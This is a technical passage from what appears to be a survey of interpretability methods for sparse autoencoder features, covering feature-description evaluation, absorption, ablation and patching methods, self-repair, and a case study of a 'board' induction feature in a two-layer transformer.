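Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues that had scored at least 0.8. They looked for text that fit a description but didn't make the neuron fire, and for text that made the neuron fire but didn't fit the description. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. For the second, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those fit the description.

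The neurons fired on only 64% of the examples that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the text they fired on matched. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, fired for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions were still much better than chance. Their combined score for precision and recall was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not do better (the correlation was −0.1), but all 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

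How can a description with so many errors score above 0.8? Huang, Geiger and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. The simulation test can reveal this only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts, since the other five are there because the neuron fires strongly on them. If a share p of excerpts contains "2001", the chance of this is

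```
1 − (1 − p)^5 ≈ 5p
```

For p = 0.1%, that is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the description can get a perfect score.

The error rates for neurons may not apply to SAE features, because many neurons have several unrelated meanings that no short phrase can cover. Detection has the same weakness as the neuron test, though, because it also uses randomly chosen non-activating passages.

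One remedy is to choose harder passages. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test SAE descriptions on *close negatives*, sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. In the "stop" example, these would include sentences about bus stops. They found that this exposes biases in existing methods, whose descriptions tend to be too broad. They also had the explainer divide each description into components, so it could cover more than one meaning, and refine it step by step through a tree of alternatives. Both changes improved the descriptions.

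In 2024, EleutherAI tried a different test, in which a language model writes ten new texts from the description alone and the researchers count how many activate the feature. For a significant fraction of descriptions, the model failed to write text that activated the feature. The test is good at catching descriptions that are too broad, but it can't catch ones that are too narrow. Suppose a feature activates on "don't stop" and "won't stop" but not on "bus stop". If the description is "the word 'stop'", the model will probably write some texts about bus stops, which won't activate the feature. If the description is "'stop' after 'don't'", every text may activate the feature, and the researchers won't learn that "won't stop" does too.

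Descriptions that name an abstract concept need a further check, because the feature may instead respond to a few words that often accompany the concept. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that seemed to represent reasoning. Inserting a few of the tokens associated with each feature into other text activated between 45% and 90% of the features. They also used a language model to look for counterexamples, and found that paraphrasing could stop some of the remaining features from activating. They suggest that SAE training favours such word cues because stock phrases vary much less than reasoning does and take few features to represent.

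### Whether a feature survives a paraphrase

A description may also fail because the feature itself is unreliable, so Tian and colleagues left descriptions out of their test. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the prompt for new texts made those texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many descriptions were too general. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with automatic interpretability scores (0.24). Besides the interpretable but insensitive features described earlier, Tian and colleagues found sensitive features with low scores. Most of these seemed interpretable on inspection, so the automatic scores were probably wrong.

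In a September 2026 study of TopK SAEs, Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested sensitivity by paraphrasing whole texts. GPT-4o rewrote each text with different words and sentence structure but the same meaning, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They ran the original and the paraphrase through GPT-2, averaged the residual stream at layer 8 over all the tokens in each text, and applied the SAE to the two averages. A feature's sensitivity is how often it is active for the paraphrase when it is active for the original. Because the test averages over tokens, it can't show whether the feature fires on the right one.

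The smaller SAE had 3,072 features and kept the 32 with the highest scores, while the larger one had 12,288 and kept 128. The sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 in the smaller SAE to 0.585 in the larger one. The sensitivity of common features fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956. On a second, larger collection of 1,712 text pairs, the larger SAE's rare features had a sensitivity of only 0.467.

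The rare features tended to be close to the cutoff, where a small change in wording lets other features overtake them. The proposed repair, *pairwise rank stabilization*, adds a penalty during training for each feature that is active on the original text:

```
penalty = max(0, 0.01 − (feature's score on the paraphrase − runners-up score))
```

The runners-up score is a kind of average over the eight features that just missed the cutoff on the paraphrase. The penalty is zero if the feature's score exceeds this average by at least 0.01. Training therefore pushes the feature to score higher than the features most likely to displace it.

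| SAE | Rare-feature sensitivity before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, texts used to choose the settings | 0.585 | 0.707 |
| GPT-2, new texts | 0.467 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.929 | 0.946 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.647 | 0.639 |

In GPT-2, the repair raised the reconstruction error only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888. A simpler approach, which widened the gap at the cutoff for every text, roughly quadrupled the error and made rare features less sensitive.

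But by one control measure, most of the gain from the repair came from features becoming more likely to fire whatever the text was about. The researchers checked how often rare features that were active on one text were also active on a paraphrase of a different text. With the repair, this rate rose from 45.2% to 50.7%, while the rate for true paraphrases in the same test rose from 69.0% to 75.5%. The difference between the two rates grew only from 23.8 to 24.8 percentage points.

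Losing a feature in a paraphrase is not always a failure, since some rare features may track wording or syntax, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the phrase "transcends language", describing the band BIGBANG, became "surpasses language barriers" in the paraphrase. One feature fell from 128th place to 155th and so missed the cutoff. If it stood for the word "transcends", it should have dropped out. Similarly, an induction feature should turn off when a paraphrase removes the repeated word it depends on. To interpret a low sensitivity, researchers first need to know whether the feature is supposed to track meaning or wording.

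Activations near a cutoff are also fragile in other kinds of SAE. In a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, paraphrasing the text eliminated 62% of the activations closest to the threshold, compared with 1.5% of those farthest above it.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one, leaving the general feature with exceptions that seem arbitrary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to how SAEs learn and gives the example of the word "short", which always starts with S.

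Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each of length one. On the token "short", the activation is the sum of the two. The SAE can rebuild it in either of these ways:

| Solution | Active features | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for each direction | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One "short" feature that points halfway between them | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

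Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The "starts with S" feature then learns to activate on words that start with S, except "short". In a TopK SAE, the second reconstruction also frees one of the K places for another feature.

Chanin and colleagues first reproduced this in a toy dataset with four known features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE's feature for the general one turned off whenever the specific one was present, and the specific one's decoder vector became a mixture of both.

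They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for a word's first letter. First letters make a good test because the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations directly, and picked the SAE feature whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe. No SAE feature matched the probes' accuracy. First-letter features tended to be specific but not sensitive in SAEs with few active features, and sensitive but not specific in SAEs with many.

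One feature in layer 3 appeared to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe for "starts with S" classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A second feature, for variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder vector had a component in the probe's direction only about a fifth as large as the first feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

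To find out whether the model used this contribution, the researchers set features to zero one at a time and measured how far the logit of the correct letter fell relative to those of the other letters. On the word "short", removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from that feature's decoder vector, the effect almost disappeared. So the model was getting the word's first letter from the "short" feature, through the component along the probe's direction that the feature had absorbed.

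*Feature splitting* also divides a concept among features, but it causes less trouble than absorption because the features together still cover the concept. In another SAE, for example, one feature fired on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues therefore first grouped such features, and counted absorption only if all of them stayed off on a word that the probe classified correctly. They also required that a single other feature have by far the largest effect on the answer and point at least slightly in the probe's direction. The *absorption rate* is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

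By this measure, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to a later token.

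An automatic description can easily miss exceptions like these. If the description is "words that start with S", all the passages that activate the feature fit it, and a random sample of passages that don't activate the feature is unlikely to include "short". Better SAE designs might remove the exceptions, but Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity declined as width increased in all seven designs they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, which researchers developed to deal with the problems of wide dictionaries. Their measure doesn't separate absorption from other causes, so the decline could have more than one cause.

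## Measuring what a feature changes

A researcher can predict a feature's effects from the model's weights, or change the feature in a running model and see what happens. The weights give a prediction for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on any text, but this prediction covers only the feature's direct path to the output. Interventions also capture effects that pass through later layers, but only on the prompts the researcher tries.

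### The direct logit effect

An active feature adds its activation a times its decoder vector d to the residual stream. If the stream went straight to the unembedding matrix, this would add a × (d · u) to the logit of a token with unembedding vector u. But the stream first passes through layer normalisation, which typically subtracts the mean of the stream vector's entries, divides the result by a scale S proportional to its length, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight.

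Only the division is nonlinear, since S depends on the whole vector. Researchers therefore hold S at its value in the ordinary run, which makes the whole step linear. The feature's *direct logit effect* on the token is then

```
a × (N(d) · u) / S
```

where N subtracts the mean and applies the learned weights. The product N(d) · u is the same for every text, and researchers call it the feature's *logit weight* for that token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logit weights matter.

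Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residual stream has two dimensions and normalisation just divides the stream by its length. The rest of the model has written (0, 1.8) to the stream. A feature with decoder vector (1, 0) and activation 2.4 adds (2.4, 0), which brings the stream to (2.4, 1.8), with length 3. After normalisation, the feature's contribution is (2.4, 0)/3 = (0.8, 0).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit before | Direct effect | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
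|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | (5, 0) | 0 | +4 | 4 | 3% | 72% |
| ran | (0, 5) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 63% | 27% |
| flew | (−3, 4) | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0 | 34% | 1% |

The probability of "ran" falls by more than half although its logit stays the same, because "sat" takes a larger share of the total.

The "before" columns keep S at 3. If the researcher actually removed the feature, the stream would shrink to length 1.8 and normalisation would enlarge what was left. The logits of "ran" and "flew" would be 5 and 4, and the probability of "sat" would be 0.5% instead of 3%.

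Bricken and colleagues list three ways in which logit weights can overstate a feature's real effect:

- The weights may be too small to matter, even after multiplication by the activation.
- The feature may fire only where other features make its tokens extremely unlikely. If the rest of the model had given "sat" a logit of −10, the same +4 would raise its probability only from about 0.0001% to 0.01%.
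- Holding S fixed may be a poor approximation.

### Checking the Arabic-script feature

"Towards Monosemanticity" tested for these problems with the Arabic-script feature. Most of the feature's logit weights were close to zero, but a small group was far higher. Those weights belonged to Arabic characters and to tokens that help encode them, such as the first half of a split letter.

The logit weights near zero are probably mostly interference. Bricken and colleagues found a similar feature in a second transformer trained on the same data from a different random initialization. Both features had high weights for Arabic tokens, but their weights for other tokens were mostly unrelated. A feature's highest logit weights are therefore more informative than the small differences among the rest.

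The researchers then ablated the feature by running a text through the model as far as the MLP, subtracting the feature's contribution at every token, and running the rest of the model. In a short passage where the feature had been active throughout, the model became worse at predicting every Arabic token and better at predicting the full stop. Other passages gave similar results, with larger effects where the feature was more active. The only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

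They also tried the reverse by giving the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and pinning the feature at the highest activation they had observed. The model then produced text that fitted the interpretation of the feature as Arabic script.

These results rule out the three problems for this feature, at least on the texts shown. But the model has only one layer, so the feature can't act through later ones. In a deeper model, a feature's direct effect on the logits may be a small part of what it does.

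### How many features promote recognisable tokens

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied this kind of calculation to whole dictionaries in three larger models. They computed two lists of scores for each feature:

- The dot products of its encoder vector with the token embeddings estimate which input tokens switch the feature on.
- The dot products of its normalised decoder vector with the unembedding vectors estimate which output tokens it promotes.

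They counted a list as token-coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on few tokens. One feature whose list passed, in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, had "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top output tokens.

By the output scores, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B. Liu and Deng set the thresholds at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through each model. With looser thresholds about half of the features passed, and with stricter ones about a tenth. The pattern across layers changed much less with the thresholds. In both Gemma models, the share of features that passed was high in the early layers, lower in the middle, and high again near the end.

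Llama 3.1 8B showed a different pattern. Almost no features passed on the output scores in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. Many features passed on the input scores in the early layers, but hardly any did after the first third of the model. Liu and Deng conclude that early features in Llama recognise input tokens and late ones predict output tokens.

They attribute the difference to the models' embeddings. Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, whereas Gemma uses one matrix for both. In Gemma, a feature whose decoder vector only represents the current token, such as "freezer", will therefore also seem to promote "freezer" as the next token. This may explain why some of the early features passed.

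To test the predictions, the researchers ablated up to 100 token-coherent features in each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama. For each feature, they used the prompt on which it was most active and measured how much the ablation changed the logit of its top output token. As a control, they ablated a feature that had failed all three tests, had a decoder vector of about the same length, and fired at the same position in the same prompt. The token-coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits for token-coherent features and 0.02 to 0.13 for controls.

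Some of this gap was to be expected, since the control feature had no particular connection to the token they measured. But the token-coherent features also changed the whole output distribution much more than the controls did. A more serious problem is that Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but apparently not the activations. Ablation removes the activation times the decoder vector, and they chose each prompt because the token-coherent feature peaked there, so the controls may have had less effect because they were less active.

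Most features failed the output test, but some of them may still affect later attention heads or later features. Those effects can't be seen from the unembedding matrix.

### Feature ablation

To ablate a feature, a researcher subtracts its activation times its decoder vector from the model's activations, then runs the rest of the model. The resulting change in the output is the feature's *total effect* on that prompt, which includes its direct effect and its effects through later layers. A large change shows that the model's output depends on the feature for that prompt, but the effect may differ on other prompts.

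A small change is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the feature or another feature may supply the same information. For example, ablating the main "starts with S" feature on the word "short" would do nothing, because the "short" feature has absorbed "starts with S" and the main feature is already off.

A decoder vector can also match a true feature but have no effect if the encoder never activates it when that feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes this point about SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. Its proposed test presents one true feature at a time, ablates the matching SAE feature, and divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in all the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation changed the intended output about as much as it changed the others on average.

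Ablating every feature in a large dictionary takes a lot of computation because each ablation needs its own run. Researchers can estimate the effect with less computation by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with small changes in the activation. In experiments on four models, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that gradient estimates matched the sign of the real ablation effect far more often than estimates based on probes.

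### Activation patching

Ablation removes everything a component contributes. *Activation patching* is more selective, because it replaces an activation with its value from another prompt, and only the differences between the two prompts can matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with a model's knowledge of landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
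2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other activations.

If patching an activation between two prompts that name different landmarks changes the output, that activation carries information about the landmark. Activations that only encode that the sentence is in English are the same in both runs, so patching them has no effect. To find those, a researcher would compare the English prompt with an Italian version of it.

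Researchers can patch in two directions, and each tests something different. Suppose the clean prompt is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the corrupted prompt replaces "sat" with "ran", and a feature means "'sat' is next by induction".

- In *noising*, the researcher runs the clean prompt but gives the feature its value from the corrupted prompt, which is probably zero. If the model stops predicting "sat", the feature was necessary.
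- In *denoising*, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt but gives the feature its value from the clean one. If the model now predicts "sat", the feature was sufficient.

Noising and denoising can give different results. In the corrupted run, a feature for "ran" may still be on, so turning on the "sat" feature may not be enough. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two extreme cases. If the behaviour requires both components A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. In the second case, a researcher who used only noising, one component at a time, would miss both.

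Sufficiency also doesn't show that a component produces a behaviour on its own. A component late in a computation already contains the results of the earlier steps, so patching it can restore the behaviour even though the earlier components are still corrupted.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different conclusions. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, here the logit of "sat" minus the logit of "ran". Components add to the residual stream, so they tend to change this difference by a fixed amount. By contrast, adding 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can improve just because a patch damages the model and lowers the wrong answer's logit, so Heimersheim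 and Nanda recommend checking each logit separately.

### Path patching

Ablation and ordinary patching affect every later component at once. *Path patching* changes only what one chosen component receives, so it can separate a feature's direct effect from its effects through later layers. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops this method to test claims about where a behaviour is located.

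Suppose ablating a feature lowers the logit of "sat" by 1.5. To measure the direct path, the researcher subtracts the feature's contribution only from the input to the final normalisation and unembedding, and keeps the outputs of all later heads and MLPs as they were. To measure the path through one later MLP, the researcher subtracts it only from that MLP's input, and lets just the resulting change in the MLP's output reach the unembedding. The results might be:

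| What the researcher removes | Change in the logit of "sat" |
|---|---|
| The direct path | −2.0 |
| The path through the later MLP | +0.5 |
| The feature everywhere | −1.5 |

In this invented case, the feature promotes "sat" directly, and the MLP partly cancels that effect. A feature that worked entirely through the MLP could produce the same total change of −1.5, so ablation alone can't distinguish the two cases. The changes add up exactly here, but in a real model they may not, because later components are nonlinear and can affect one another.

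### Steering

In *steering*, a researcher forces a feature to a chosen value, often on a prompt where it would normally be off. For example, a researcher might force the Arabic-script feature on after a list of numbers. If the output changes as predicted, the feature's direction can cause the behaviour. But the model may never use the direction that way on its own, because the forced value may be higher than any that occurs naturally, or the feature may be active alongside others that never normally occur with it.

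Forcing a feature to a chosen value may also affect the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a study in which patching a set of directions changed a model's behaviour by activating an otherwise dormant pathway, though other researchers dispute that interpretation. Steering results are therefore more convincing when ablating the feature on natural text has the opposite effect, as it did for the Arabic-script feature.

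A failure to find an effect can also be misleading. In one test on artificial data in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an SAE feature pointed in roughly the opposite direction to the true one. Turning it on pushed the output below zero, and a ReLU set the negative output to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

### What to put in place of the removed activation

Researchers commonly replace an ablated activation in one of three ways. *Zero ablation* sets it to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over a set of texts, and *resample ablation* sets it to its value on another text chosen at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special meaning for a head or neuron. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every input, later layers may depend on that vector as a constant. Zero ablation removes this constant along with the information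 about the current text, while mean ablation removes only the information.

How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most involved in grammar in several models and compared how much accuracy fell under each method. The drops were almost perfectly correlated in five of the models (0.988 to 0.999), where average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages were often far from zero.

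Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the component carried. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the input look like a different one or put the model into a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage, a method they call *optimal ablation*.

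"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares the methods on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage, did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. The optimal constant contains no information about the prompt either, so the extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later parts of the model. For a typical component, spoofing therefore accounts for about two thirds of the effect of mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the effect of zero ablation.

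*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the three replacements on one scale. It compares a component's activation on two matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false one. A dose of +1 leaves the activation at its ordinary value, −1 replaces it with its value on the other prompt, and 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two prompts.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, and the doses are:

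| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |
| 4 (mean ablation) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (resampled from a true statement) | +1 | −1 |
| 2 (resampled from a false statement) | −1 | +1 |

On the true statement, zero ablation pushes the neuron past the value that signals "false", and on the false statement it doubles the signal the researcher meant to delete.

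An SAE feature is off on most tokens, so zero is one of its normal values and its mean over ordinary text is close to zero. Zero ablation and mean ablation are therefore nearly the same. But if researchers take the mean over prompts chosen because they activate the feature, it is close to the feature's full activation, and mean ablation removes almost nothing.

This may explain a puzzling result that an independent researcher posted in May 2026. The experiment tested which attention heads activate an induction feature. The feature, from an SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, fired on the second occurrence of a recently repeated word or phrase. Zero-ablating one head in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, but mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. Mean-ablating any single head in the layer changed the activation by at most 14%.

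The researcher concluded that the apparent link between the head and the feature depended on the method, and blamed zero ablation for putting the model into an unfamiliar state. But the head's mean output was calculated from the same test prompts, all of which contained a repeated token. If the head writes roughly the same signal for a repeated token on every prompt, the mean preserves that signal, and the feature should stay on even if the head is its main cause. Replacing the head's output with its output on prompts without repetition would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment didn't include that test and covered only one layer of one model.

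### What to do with the reconstruction error

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so a researcher who ablates a feature has to decide what to do with the error. In the toy SAE described earlier, the activation was (2, 0.1), the reconstruction was (1.8, 0) and the error was (0.2, 0.1). Ablating the feature leaves (0.2, 0.1) if the researcher keeps the error, but (0, 0) if the researcher passes on only the reconstruction, which removes the error as well as the feature.

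That extra loss can be large. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that replacing activations with their reconstructions can make a model perform like one trained with 10% of the computing power. The errors also seem more harmful than their size would suggest. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed that a reconstruction changes the model's predictions significantly more than a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The gap was generally smaller when the random changes resembled natural variation in the activations, and in layer 6 it nearly disappeared.

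Most researchers therefore keep the error, as Liu and Deng did. If they don't, they should at least compare the ablated run with a run on the full reconstruction, so that the error is missing from both.

Keeping the error solves only part of the problem, because the error can contain some of the feature. In the toy example, the SAE underestimated the feature's strength, so the 0.2 that remains is in the feature's own direction, and ablation removes only 90% of the feature.

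Researchers can also miss part of an intervention's effect when they trace it into a later layer with that layer's own SAE. The intervention changes the later layer's activations, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) shows that researchers who reuse the SAE's error from before the intervention leave this change out of their measurements.

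### Which controls to compare with

Removing almost anything from a model changes its output a little, so researchers need to compare a feature's effect with that of a control. A randomly chosen SAE feature is a poor control because it is probably inactive, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. A better control is a feature that is active at the same token, with a similar activation and a decoder vector of similar length. Liu and Deng's controls may not have had similar activations.

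*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applies a stricter test to attention heads. It picks the five heads with the largest effects on a copying task in one set of prompts, measures them again on new prompts, and compares them with 1,000 sets of matched controls. The new prompts matter because some of the top heads in any sample probably ranked highly by chance. On the new prompts, the five heads had a significantly larger effect than the controls (p = 0.001).

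The same study found a programming mistake that no choice of controls would fix. Researchers who want to remove one head sometimes set part of the attention layer's final output to zero, but by then the model has mixed the heads together. Effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of top five heads did not overlap.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also mislead because later components may make up for part of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Researchers now call this *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it for a single head as

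```
self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)
```

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

Some of it comes from layer normalisation alone. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges every remaining contribution. If S is the scale before ablation and S′ the scale after it,

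```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)
```

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. In one head they examined closely, zero ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream on all of the tokens where the head mattered most, and resample ablation did so on 91% of them.

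They also found *erasure*, in which a later neuron partly cancels what an earlier head has written. If the head adds 1 to a logit and the neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This is the head's net contribution, although the small drop looks like repair. The direct logit effect of 1 overstates this because it leaves out the neuron's response.

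A true backup contributes little until the main component fails. Ablating the main component therefore understates that component's importance, because the backup takes over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backups by ablating each candidate twice, once with the main components in place and once without them. Ablating a backup has little effect the first time and a large effect the second.

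Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair is usually cancellation that was already present before the intervention. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct verdict. They moved the values of these neurons step by step towards their values on the opposite statement, and measured how the contributions of later neurons and other directions changed.

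Of the 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly linearly from the start, whereas a backup that switches on only after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. Of these 68, 52 counteracted the main neurons, and did so less as the main signal weakened. The responses were roughly linear only within the natural range of activations and flattened beyond it, so effects measured with extreme steering may not apply to ordinary text.

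These results come from a single true-or-false task, and the researchers chose the later directions for promoting or suppressing words related to truth. In a second test, on the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair the researchers checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The difference may come from the intervention, since swapping in the value from an opposite statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

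A researcher can check whether self-repair is hiding a feature's effect by comparing the total effect from ablation with the direct effect from path patching. Self-repair may be less of a problem for induction. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads and previous-token heads are not self-repaired, but they didn't test this systematically.

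## A complete case study: the "board" induction feature

Kissane and colleagues studied when a single SAE feature fires, what computes it and what it changes. They described the results in 2024, first in the post *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, which followed a two-week research sprint, and then in their paper on attention SAEs. The feature seems to mean "'board' is next by induction". For example, it fires on the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black".

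### The model and the SAE

The feature comes from GELU-2L, a two-layer transformer that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research. The second layer has eight attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average of value vectors, a list of 64 numbers called z. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAE on the eight lists joined end to end, before the output matrix mixes them, so each block of 64 numbers in a feature's encoder or decoder vector belongs to a known head. Because the output matrix is linear, they expected an SAE trained after it to find the same features.

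The SAE has 16,384 features, 32 times as many as the 512 numbers it reconstructs, and about 12 are active on a typical token. The researchers trained it on two billion tokens, of which 80% were web text and 20% code. To measure its quality, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the damage with that of setting the activations to zero:

```
loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)
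```

The result was about 87%, so if zeroing the activations raised the loss by 1, using the reconstruction would raise it by about 0.13. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zero may be too harsh a baseline. If so, the SAE looks better than it would if compared with mean ablation.

About 24% of the features were *dead*, meaning they almost never fired. Attention SAEs are especially prone to this. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. An SAE feature that starts in a random direction may therefore point largely into unused space. In an SAE with a million features for Llama 3.1 8B, 87% were dead. Starting the features in the dimensions the outputs use, together with a different optimiser,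 cut this to less than 1%. Wang and colleagues measured attention outputs after the output matrix, which compresses them further, so the problem may be milder for SAEs trained on z.

### When the feature fires

The "board" feature was number 14 of the first 50 that the researchers looked through. It fired on repeated tokens, the token it promoted most was "board", and the block of its decoder vector that belongs to head 1.6 was relatively long. (Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 1.6 is the seventh head in the second layer.) The researchers confirmed that head 1.6 is an induction head by testing it on repeated random tokens. Nanda had already run the same test on about 40 models in *Induction Mosaic*.

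From these clues they hypothesized that the feature fires on the second occurrence of a token A in text of the form "A board … A". Their proxy was a program that marks such places, along with some cases of *fuzzy* induction, where the match is looser. They then made the same kinds of plots that Bricken and colleagues had used for Arabic script. When the feature was strongly active, the proxy was nearly always active too. Weak activations included many false positives, where the feature fired but the proxy did not. Most of the feature's total activation still came from "board" induction.

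Kissane and colleagues suggest three reasons for the false positives:

- The proxy misses some real cases. When they read false positives from the middle of the activation range, they found fuzzy "board" induction that the program had not marked.
- The SAE is too small. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 features can't have an induction feature for each one. It may use a weak "board" activation as part of its reconstruction of something else.
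- In superposition, other features cause interference.

Only the first of these rests on examples they read.

They also looked for false negatives, places where the proxy was active but the feature was not. They found 68 in a million tokens and checked them all by hand. In every case, they judged that "board" was clearly not the right prediction, even though the text technically fitted the pattern. Often there was a stronger case of induction for another token. In one example, from a program's source code, "on" comes before "Board" in one line and before "Challenge", "Offer" and other words in the lines that follow. Each of these words appears twice in its line, so by its second appearance, the nearest earlier example of "on" was followed by that word and not by "Board".

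The induction rule doesn't specify which successor to predict when a token has had several. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) found that the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B use different, context-dependent strategies to choose among the candidates. So a "board" feature can reasonably stay off when another successor is a better guess.

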